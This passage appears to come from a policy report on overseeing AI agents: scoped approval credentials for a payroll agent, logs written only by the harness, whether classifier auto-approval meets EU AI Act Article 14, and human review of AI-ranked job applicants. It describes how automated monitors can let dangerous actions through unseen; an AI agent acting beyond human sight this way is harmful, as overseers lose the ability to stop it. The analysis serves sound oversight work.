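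Some products restrict what a single approval can cover. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources issues a credential that lists the staff records the agent may use and the most it may transfer, and hardware outside the agent checks every action against these limits. Like a grant for a batch of emails, this replaces many small confirmations with a single specific approval. However, this description comes from the company itself, and an error within the limits would still go through.

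In all sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited, only the harness wrote the record, which is a more basic weakness in products' logs than the choice of defaults. A buyer who needs evidence for an auditor or a court should therefore ask what a vendor's log contains and which outside system keeps a copy, since the phrase "full logging" in a brochure doesn't specify either.

### Does automated review count as human oversight?

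Some laws require human oversight, and it is unclear whether a user who lets a classifier approve an agent's actions still has it. In the EU, this would matter to a company that used an agent to screen job applicants after December 2027, but not for most coding and office work, which isn't high-risk. In Korea, it may already matter for high-impact AI.

A company could argue that automated review is compatible with Article 14 because the article concerns what people are able to do and doesn't require them to approve every step. The Act's preamble describes an overseer who can decide "if, when and how to intervene". In auto mode, a user can still watch the agent, interrupt it, prohibit certain actions or return to manual approval. The lawmakers required people to confirm individual results in biometric identification, which suggests that they deliberately left this requirement out elsewhere.

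The company could also argue that manual approval is a poor defence against automation bias, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Letting a classifier handle routine steps could leave people with enough attention for important decisions.

The opposite reading is that a classifier's approval can't be human oversight, because the classifier is another automated system. If it allows an email, nobody sees the email before it is sent, and interrupting the agent afterwards is too late to stop it. People who review only the actions the classifier blocked won't learn about the dangerous ones it allowed. IMDA's framework partly supports this reading, because it treats automated monitoring as a complement to human oversight and recommends human approval for irreversible actions.

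Automated review alone probably wouldn't satisfy Article 14, because it doesn't help anyone understand the system's limitations or ensure that somebody can step in. But the Act doesn't prohibit automated review, so a company could plausibly comply by using a classifier for routine steps and trained people for the decisions that affect applicants. No regulator has had to enforce these duties yet, and a stricter interpretation is possible.

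X0PA, a recruitment software company whose system IMDA describes, keeps people in charge of shortlisting and final selection. This division is sensible, but the agent can still in effect reject applicants without review, for example if it ranks 400 and the recruiter looks only at the top 20. The recruiter should also examine a sample of the rest and know which applicants the ranking tends to misjudge, such as those with unusual career paths. A company that relies on manual approval for any of these steps should set this explicitly, because the vendor may later change the default.
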